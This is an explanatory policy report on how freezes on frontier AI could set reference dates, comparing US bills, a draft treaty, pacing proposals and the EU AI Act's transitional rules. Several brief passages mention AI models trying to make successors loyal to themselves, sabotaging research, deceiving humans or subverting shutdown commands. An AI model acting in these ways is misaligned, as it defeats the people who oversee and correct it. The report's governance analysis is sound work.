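# Choosing a reference date for a regulatory freeze on frontier AI development

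## What a reference date does in a freeze on frontier AI

A regulatory freeze on frontier AI is a legal rule that stops some training or deployment of the most capable AI systems from going beyond where it stood on a stated day, called the reference date. Developers may continue at least some of what they were already doing on that date, but must stop anything that goes further. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several pauses, caps and bans of this kind since 2023. They have written a great deal about what to stop and how to check that it has stopped, but rather little about which reference date to use.

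The reference date matters because "frontier" is relative. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms produce them. The models that belong in the class change every few months, so a law against going "beyond the frontier" needs a date to define what it forbids.

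### What a freeze would regulate

A developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs improve. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer reshapes the model's behaviour, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring signal strengthens whatever worked. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A figure such as 10^25 FLOP is a total for the run, not a rate per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reports that the compute behind top models rose about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

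Deployment means putting a model to use. It is internal when the company's own staff and software use the model, and public when outsiders can. Limited releases fall between the two. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave one model both a limited and a public release (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with filters that sent sensitive requests to a weaker one.

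A freeze has to specify whether it covers training, internal use, public release, or some combination of these. If it covers only public release, a lab can keep training stronger models and using them internally, including for research on the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants risk assessments before each training run, before internal use, and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

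### Whether any freeze is in force

No binding freeze on frontier AI development exists as of December 2026. In the United States, Sen. Bernie Sanders was still asking the Senate for one in early December, as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). His bill is in committee in both chambers, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Perez finds that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to halt a system. He also reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. His work concerns halting systems already in operation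 rather than freezing development.

The closest thing to a binding stop was a US Commerce Department order issued on 12 June 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5. It required Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two named models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The order was an export-control measure that restricted access to those models but did not limit what anyone could train.

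Other restraint has been voluntary. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continues.

### Five dates

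People arguing about "the date" of a law may mean different days. Sponsors announce a bill when they tell the public it is coming, and introduce it when they file its text in the legislature. The bill becomes law on enactment, and its duties begin to bind on entry into force. Drafters choose the reference date separately, and can set it on any of these four days or on another day in the past or future.

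The gaps between these days can range from nothing to more than a year. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced his freeze bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and he and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). New York enacted its RAISE Act, which places transparency and safety duties on frontier developers, on 19 December 2025, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BLG's *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (2026). Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March 2026, and its ban on construction would begin on the day of enactment.

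A hypothetical law and three hypothetical developers illustrate the differences. Lab A already has a model on the market when the bill is introduced. Lab B is training a model on the day the bill is enacted. Lab C is founded a month after enactment.

| Day | The law | The labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | | Lab A releases its model to the public |
| 1 January 2027 | Possible reference date, six months before enactment | |
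| 15 January 2027 | Announcement | |
| 1 March 2027 | Introduction | |
| 1 April 2027 | | Lab B starts a training run |
| 1 July 2027 | Enactment, and possible reference date | Lab B is halfway through its run |
| 1 August 2027 | | Investors found Lab C |
| 1 October 2027 | | Lab B finishes its run and releases the model |
| 1 December 2027 | | Lab C starts its first run |
| 1 January 2028 | Possible reference date, six months after enactment | |
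| 1 April 2028 | Entry into force | Lab C is still training |

Suppose a fairly generous law bans anyone from training or deploying a frontier model from 1 April 2028, with two exceptions. A model that was publicly available on the reference date may remain available, and a lab with a training run under way on that date may finish it and release the result.

| Reference date | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
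|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Keeps its model on the market | May release its model in October 2027 but must withdraw it on 1 April 2028 | Must abandon its run on 1 April 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | Keeps its model, and may finish any successor it was training that day | Finishes its run and keeps its model on the market | Must abandon its run on 1 April 2028 |
| 1 January 2028 | Keeps its model, plus any successor it has released or begun to train by then | Keeps its model on the market | May finish its run and release the model |

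Lab A keeps its model whatever the date. Lab B's position depends on whether the date falls before or after the start of its run in April 2027, and Lab C's on whether it falls before or after December. With the latest date, Lab C stands exactly where Lab B stands with the middle one. (The table also holds everyone's behaviour still, which is unrealistic. A lab that learns in July of a cut-off in January has six months in which to start something.)

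The earliest date falls two weeks before the announcement, so nobody could have acted on it. Lab B knew about the bill when it began its run a month after introduction, but it could not know whether the bill would pass. Nothing it does before April 2028 is illegal. A reference date earlier than entry into force withholds protection from what happens in the interval without forbidding it. The lack of protection may be enough to deter a company about to spend a billion dollars.

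Drafters also choose whether to spare work already under way. Under the text of the data center bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, construction "may not commence or proceed", which covers existing projects as well as new ones. If a freeze on training used the same words and took effect on enactment, Lab B would have to stop its run on 1 July 2027, three months in, with no exemption for having started before the freeze.

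### What the freeze attaches to

The hypothetical law covered both finished models and training runs. Drafters could instead tie a freeze to only one of these, or to something else, which would change the effect of the 1 July 2027 date.

In a freeze on finished models, the date determines which models are allowed. Models finished by 1 July may stay in use, and no others may be added. Lab A can keep its finished model, but Lab B's half-trained model doesn't qualify. However, training rarely ends when a model is considered finished. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed its large gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that post-training had grown from about 1 percent of a model's training compute to between 10 and 20 percent. Lab A could therefore keep its listed model and train it into something much stronger.

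A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), closes that gap with a second limit. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and, for models created before it enters into force, post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The second limit is important because, by its count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

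A freeze on training runs places the burden on Lab B. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that prohibits runs above a compute threshold but permits inference (the everyday running of a model) on existing systems, on the ground that those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Lab A can go on serving its customers as before. Whether Lab B can continue depends on whether its run counts as having started by the reference date. That can be unclear, because runs routinely fail partway and restart from a saved checkpoint. The statute would need to say whether a run that crashes on 30 June and restarts on 2 July is still the same run.

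Some proposals use a model instead of a date as the reference point. A 2023 open letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), asked labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's leading model.

A ceiling on compute can work without a reference date. Anyone may train below the ceiling at any time, so Lab C can start work the day it opens. The date matters only if the drafters based the ceiling on the largest run of a particular day. This rule favors newcomers, but a cap on compute will not pause AI development even if it sits below current practice, as Finke argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that a given amount of compute can produce. Lab C might lawfully train a more capable model than Lab A's older and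 larger one.

A ban on a level of capability can make the date irrelevant in a harsher way, by covering AI already in use. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems for what they can do or could easily be modified to do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that AI already in use has these traits. If that reading is right, a release date in 2026 would not help Lab A unless the drafters exempted older models. The drafters could instead forbid anything more capable than the best model as of 1 July 2027. The date would then matter again, but someone would have to establish how capable that model was.

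A freeze can also apply to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI rules to apply to large developers, with a trigger such as annual spending on research or compute. They were considering risk regulation, not a freeze, but the same trigger would work for a freeze. The reference date would then fix a list of firms. If the listed firms must stop, Lab C may carry on until somebody updates the list, but if only the listed firms may operate, Lab C can never train.

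### Protection for developers and for the public

The protection discussed so far is for the developer. Lab A wants more than an exemption on the first day. Grandfathering exempts activity that existed before a date from a rule that binds later activity, but it doesn't limit what the next legislature may do. Under a standstill clause, the government also promises not to make the rules more restrictive than they were at a given time. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes the 10-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, which would have frozen regulation rather than AI development.

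The public has the opposite worry, that a later government will give way and raise the ceiling. The principle of non-regression addresses this by barring any reduction in a level of protection already granted. A mild version appears in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits of AI developers. Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only less stringent state AI laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States could then exceed the federal level of protection but not go below it.

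Either promise causes problems when circumstances change. Finke expects an international limit on compute to rise in steps as signatories meet agreed conditions, and a strict non-regression rule would block every increase. A strict standstill promise to Lab A would conflict with another part of the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that this part would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

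The Fable 5 episode gives an idea of how soon that conflict might arise. Three days after the model became public, the government acted on a demonstrated way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capability. If the government had given Anthropic a standstill promise with a reference date of 9 June, it would have had to break the promise or leave the model available while the two sides argued.

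## What AI freeze proposals use as their baseline

The best-known call for a freeze, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, set its limit at GPT-4 and had no reference date. More than a thousand executives, scientists and AI researchers signed it, according to the findings of the U.S. Senate bill on data centers. The letter called for a pause that would start immediately and last at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the pause could not happen quickly.

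Later proposals use a date fixed by law, a date that moves with the calendar, or a waiting period that begins with an event. They describe at length what should stop, but readers often have to infer what would happen to Lab A's finished model and Lab B's half-finished training run.

### A model as the reference point

With GPT-4 as the ceiling, no lab had to withdraw anything, since OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 and its rivals their weaker models.

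This baseline was harder to apply to unfinished runs. The signatories asked for a pause in training, which covered runs already under way, but only those heading for something more powerful than GPT-4. A developer can't be sure of that halfway through. It can compare the compute it plans to use with GPT-4's, or it can finish the run and test the model, but by then it may have already trained a model that the pause covered. "More powerful" could also mean more compute, better test scores or more dangerous abilities, and a model may exceed GPT-4 on some of these but not others.

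This design favors latecomers. Lab C could start from nothing and train up to GPT-4's level, while OpenAI could not go beyond it. A long enough pause would eliminate the leader's advantage, so leaders have a reason to dislike it and everyone else may have a reason to sign.

If the developer keeps a reference model's weights, inspectors can run the model again years later and compare a new system with it directly, which they can't do with a date. However, the model soon becomes outdated. Models far stronger than GPT-4 are now in everyday use, and a law enacted today with the letter's wording would stop labs from training replacements for products they already sell. This would be a serious problem in a freeze with no end date, though it hardly mattered for a six-month pause.

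### Fixed dates and half-finished work

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty appears to rely only on compute ceilings. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require neither for smaller runs.

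But the prohibition starts below the amount of compute used to train models already in use. By the drafters' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, since the drafters want to preserve access to current AI, but nobody could lawfully train either again. The treaty's entry into force is therefore its reference date, because models above the ceiling may exist only if they were trained before then.

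The drafters chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting the ceiling too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They would also restrict research into algorithms, since a compute ceiling alone would not stop models from improving. The parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards, so the thresholds themselves do not commit them to a standstill.

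Read literally, the treaty would require Lab B to stop training when its total compute passed 10^24 FLOP, regardless of when it began. If Lab B had already used 6 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty entered into force, it might argue that its latest checkpoint is an existing model. If that argument succeeded, it could use the checkpoint and post-train it with up to 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute it had already used.

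Lab C could never train at the scale of DeepSeek-R1. But because DeepSeek published R1's weights, Lab C could download the model and presumably train it further within the same 10^23 limit, if the authorities approved. It would still trail any lab with a stronger model whose weights are not public.

The data center bill, S. 4214, instead freezes the buildings and equipment that house the computation. It bans upgrades to existing AI data centers as well as construction of new ones. The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data center as a site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or a site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very high power per server rack or liquid cooling.

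The moratorium would let Lab A and Lab B keep using their existing buildings, and it doesn't prohibit training runs. But its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. If so, the bill would roughly fix the stock of computing power on the day of enactment without limiting how labs used it.

Half-finished buildings get no protection, so Lab C would have to rent space from companies that finished theirs in time, and those companies could charge more as a result.

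The moratorium also has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect communities, electricity bills and the climate from later data centers. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

### Whether the Sanders-Casar bill spares existing models

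S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause and a ban on certain "precursor" traits. According to Landes, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would fall below this threshold.

Sanders promised an "immediate pause" in a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and review processes, but the sponsors' summary includes no deadline. After that, Roll Call reported, developers would submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public deployment. Lab B would presumably have to suspend a run above the threshold without knowing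 for how long. Lab C would face the same threshold and approval process.

The ban on precursor traits threatens Lab A more. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, quotes the bill as defining a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and listing six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. By Casar's account, others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing or funding a system that displays even one of these traits, or from deploying it internally or externally.

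The word "possess" makes it urgent to settle how the ban treats existing models. A lab can comply with a ban on development by stopping work, but under a ban on possession it may have to delete or alter a model it finished years ago, and so may anyone who downloaded a copy. Owners could object on constitutional grounds to losing property they acquired lawfully. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

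Schlangen objects that the ban reaches AI already in use. He bases this on the sponsors' September release, in which they assert that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

A press release doesn't determine what a statute means, and a court would want evidence about a particular model. A developer could also argue that a system "automates" AI research only when it does the whole job. That defence seems weak for the strongest models, because the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used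 in the research. He acknowledges that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

An exemption for existing models would answer Schlangen's objection, but neither the release nor the one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentions one. In both, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. This suggests that developers would have to alter their existing models. Casar told reporters in September, two months before Schlangen's article, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That doesn't answer the objection, because a law could spare most AI and still outlaw every frontier model.

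The wording Schlangen quotes and the sponsors' own descriptions suggest that a model with a listed trait would not be exempt for predating the freeze. Neither mentions a transitional clause, but that doesn't prove there is none, because sponsors sometimes leave such clauses out of summaries.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Later legislation may still reuse its wording. Casar wants a narrower "skinny bill" in the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, where, according to Reason, the term appears once and is not defined.

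### Pacing by shares of compute or by risk

*How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, and only the simplest is a freeze in the ordinary sense. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published it soon after more than a thousand AI company employees called for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

One option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company keeps to itself. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The reference date is the day the pause starts. Lab A can keep its model on the market but must leave idle any chips not serving customers. Lab B has to stop. Lab C has no model of its own to serve, so if the rule covers it at all, it would have to run somebody else's.

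The pause would still allow a little progress. Companies might generate large amounts of training data to use once it ended, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can adopt a more sustainable rule.

Another option would split each company's compute by percentage, for example with at least 70 percent for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it must publish. The remaining 5 percent could go to making models more capable. This rule needs no reference date. Lab B may finish its run if the work fits within the permitted share. But the compute allowed for capability research grows with the company's total. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 for this research, and if it bought another million it could use 100,000. The group would therefore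 have the government measure the models' capabilities and adjust the percentages.

The most ambitious option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a set level, perhaps a 1 percent existential risk per month. Lab A's model would have no protected position under this rule. If the assessors found that it was trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company might have to withdraw it, whatever its age. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if regulators run it well, but also the one most open to pressure from companies and abuse by governments.

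### A cut-off nine months in the past

The group's remaining option, an alternative to compute shares, would restrict which AIs may help with AI research. Under the suggested rule, an AI could do or help with this research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Labs could freely train and sell newer models but couldn't use them to build better ones.

Suppose Lab A finished training its model in October 2026, Lab B finishes on 1 October 2027 and Lab C on 1 June 2028. The nine-month rule enters into force on 1 April 2028.

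| Day | A model must have finished training by | Models that may assist AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | 1 July 2027 | Lab A's |
| 1 July 2028 | 1 October 2027 | Lab A's and Lab B's |
| 1 October 2028 | 1 January 2028 | Lab A's and Lab B's |
| 1 March 2029 | 1 June 2028 | Lab A's, Lab B's and Lab C's |

On the first day, the cut-off is 1 July 2027, the same as the middle reference date in the earlier example. Lab C's model would never qualify under a fixed date, but here Lab C waits nine months, as Lab B did, and can sell its model in the meantime. No lab has to abandon a training run. Lab A gets a head start because its model already qualifies when the rule begins, but only until newer models become eligible.

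The rule slows progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose a lab uses each model to help build the next, which takes 12 months. The rule extends this to 21 months, because the lab must wait nine months before using a new model as an assistant. If AI assistance cuts the building time to three months, the rule extends each generation to 12 months, four times as long. If building takes one month, the rule makes each generation ten times as long. Real progress would slow by less, because labs would keep building models with older assistants during the wait.

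This pattern may help politically, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to change little and so have less reason to oppose it. The AI Futures Project also likes that the public would probably get access to a model before the lab used it for research, whereas the usual worry is that companies will keep their strongest systems to themselves. The wait would also delay the point at which an AI capable of sabotaging research has the opportunity to do so.

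A rolling date also stays current while lawmakers debate. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post estimated that a pacing law would take four to six years to go from first draft to enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. If the slower estimate is right, a fixed date chosen in 2026 would be years out of date by the time it was enforced, while a nine-month rule would need no amendment.

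The group mentions one variation, a ban on using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research, which would again require a reference model. The group thinks a single country could manage such a ban only if the level were fairly high.

### When training ends

The nine-month rule depends on knowing the day training finished. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that it would be quite difficult to decide what counts as the end of training.

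Suppose Lab B finishes pretraining on 1 October 2027, completes three months of reinforcement learning on 1 January 2028, and then adjusts the weights every month to fix faults. If the nine-month clock starts at the end of pretraining, the model becomes eligible on 1 July 2028, although it may have gained much of its ability after October. The lab could also delay most of its reinforcement learning until the nine months were nearly over. If the clock restarts with every change to the weights, a model under regular maintenance never becomes eligible, which would give Lab B a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

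Drafters could allow a limited amount of later training before a model counts as new. The draft treaty's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training for existing models could serve as a template, though it has a different purpose. A larger allowance would discourage fewer repairs but make it easier to turn an old model into a new one under the same name. This problem looks manageable only if regulators can see the training logs, which is one reason the group wants auditors inside the companies.

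The same commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behave as intended. Public release would partly address this, because customers would use a new model throughout the nine months and report faults. But they would learn little about how it behaves when it helps design its successor, the use that most concerns the rule's supporters. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily.

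### A wait that begins with an event

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggested, among other measures, a shorter delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

If the waiting period starts when training ends, and Lab B finishes training such a model on 1 October 2027, Lab B could begin using it for research between 30 November and 30 December. Under the nine-month rule, Lab B would have to wait until July 2028. Lab A's older model would be unaffected, and Lab C would have to wait only if it produced a much stronger model of its own.

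Like Amodei's proposal, a nine-month rolling date amounts to a wait that begins when each model finishes training, so both rules need a definition of that moment. Apart from length, they differ mainly in what triggers them. The nine-month rule applies to every model, while Amodei's wait applies only after a large jump in capability, so someone has to decide how large the jump must be and what to measure it against. OpenAI's leaders have suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for their own proposed limits on AI.

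A lab could also avoid the trigger by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. If the law defines "much stronger" as a gain of ten points on some scale, a lab could release a model six points better, then another six points better than that, and gain twelve points without a wait. Drafters could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait. The law would then have a reference model again, updated each time a model completes a wait.

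### Latecomers in other countries

All these comparisons assume that Lab C is subject to the law. If it is in another country, a domestic freeze may greatly benefit it by restricting its competitors while it continues development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a halt in every country, because a pause by the United States alone might buy only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. It concludes that the United States has room to slow down temporarily and could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. A company whose position is protected by such a slowdown should expect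 the restrictions on its rivals to end at short notice.

From enactment, the data center bill would require the commerce secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. The Sanders-Casar bill relies more on diplomacy and would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

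### The proposals compared

The table applies each proposal's main restriction to the same situations. Where the published wording doesn't settle a point, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| Proposal and baseline | What it restricts | From when | Existing models | Unfinished runs | Latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter: reference model | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately, for at least six months | Stay in use | Stop if the result would exceed GPT-4 | May catch up with GPT-4 |
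| Draft treaty: ceiling and fixed date | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Entry into force | Stay in use, with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Probably stop at the ceiling | Face the same ceiling, but may use published models |
| S. 4214: fixed date | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Enactment | Stay in use | Continue, but half-built data centers stop | Must rent existing capacity |
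| S. 5493: fixed date and capability ban | Development above 10^25 operations, and any system with a precursor trait | Immediately, according to Sanders | Probably unprotected if they have a listed trait | Probably stop above the threshold | Face the same threshold, then need approval |
| Full pause: fixed date | Improving frontier models | Start of the pause | Stay in use | Stop | Have no model of their own to serve |
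| Compute shares: no date | Share of compute for capability research | Start of the rule | Stay in use | Continue within the permitted share | Face the same shares once the rule covers them |
| Risk limit: no date | Company operations above a set level of risk | Start of the rule | Stay in use only while the risk is acceptable | Continue only while the risk is acceptable | Face the same limit |
| Nine-month rule: rolling date | Using newer AIs for AI research | Start of the rule, with a cut-off that moves daily | May assist research once nine months old | Continue | Wait nine months, like everyone else |
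| Amodei's proposal: event-triggered wait | Using a much stronger model to build the next | Arrival of that model, for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Unaffected unless much stronger | Continue | Wait only after a large jump |

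## How AI laws in force treat models that came before them

The freeze proposals mostly leave readers to infer how existing models would be treated. Lawmakers who have already regulated AI had to be more explicit, because companies were selling the affected products before the laws passed. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, its duties begin in stages, and Article 111 covers AI that reached the market before those duties began. The main American laws hardly use dates and rely instead on the size of the developer.

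### General-purpose models and 2 August 2025

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, the finished products people use, from the general-purpose models inside them. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft, about three months earlier, had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk".

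A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must document the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, a provider that placed a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Lab A released a model in Europe on 1 June 2025 and a competitor released a similar one on 1 September, the competitor would have to comply at once, while Lab A would have almost two more years.

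The gap is narrower in practice because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Lab A's advantage is therefore one extra year without the risk of a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expected to intensify them after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

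When the deadline arrives, Lab A will not always have to retrain an older model or make it "unlearn" material. The guidelines exempt providers of older models where this is impossible or where recovering the information would be disproportionately hard. The provider must disclose and justify each such case.

A lab that was halfway through a training run on 2 August 2025 did not get the later deadline for models already on the market. The European Commission expected such a lab to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the model would pose systemic risk. The lab could finish its run and release the model, but it had to meet the full set of duties.

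The Commission promised "particular consideration" to providers that had not placed a model with systemic risk on the market before the date, partly so that they could release one on time. The promise concerns enforcement and doesn't give providers a legal right. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A release date is easier to establish than the start or end of training because outsiders can usually see it, but it still needs a definition. A model reaches the EU market when the provider first supplies it there commercially, for example through a download, a chatbot or a programming interface. A release in the United States alone would not have protected Lab A. The Commission also counts internal use of a model if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, so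 a model may be on the market even if no outsider has used it directly.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (MLex, *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

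The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are AI in products already under EU safety law (Annex I of the Act) and AI for a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as ranking job applicants. The duties for sensitive uses would have begun on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force, and now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gave providers four extra months to start marking AI-generated text, sound, images and video as artificial, if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

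| Kind of AI | On the EU market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates as other high-risk systems | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
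| Parts of certain large public IT systems set up under EU law | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, sound, images or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The postponement also moved the reference date. Article 111 used to exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. It now exempts those on the market before the high-risk duties begin, whenever that is. A company that first sold a system for ranking job applicants in October 2027 would have had to comply from its first sale under the old wording, but its system is exempt under the new one. If lawmakers postpone the duties again, they will enlarge the exempt group without amending Article 111.

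The same thing would happen in a freeze that protects whatever models exist when it takes effect. If legislators delayed the freeze by a year because the inspectors weren't ready, they would also protect another year of models, probably the strongest yet, unless they set the reference date separately. In the EU the change favored companies, so they had no reason to complain that it upset their legitimate expectations. Moving a date in the other direction would be harder because companies could make that complaint.

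The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties once technical standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The exemption depends on when the duties begin, so the Commission's plan would have left companies unsure which of their products would qualify.

### When a changed system loses its exemption

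An older high-risk system sold to private customers may stay exempt forever. Lawmakers wanted legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continued use of systems that people already relied on, according to the European Commission's *Recital 177*. (A recital is an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law.)

The exemption covers a type of system, not only the copies already sold. If a company lawfully supplied a single unit before the date, the European Parliament and Council would let it keep supplying units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. One early customer is therefore enough to obtain the exemption, which gives companies a reason to hurry a product out before the deadline.

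Under the EU AI Act, a significant change in a system's design after the date ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full. Recital 177 equates such a change with a "substantial modification", a term used elsewhere in the Act. Under Recital 128, a changed system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if the change may affect its compliance with the Act, as a new operating system or software architecture might. There is a conditional exception for systems that keep learning automatically after release.

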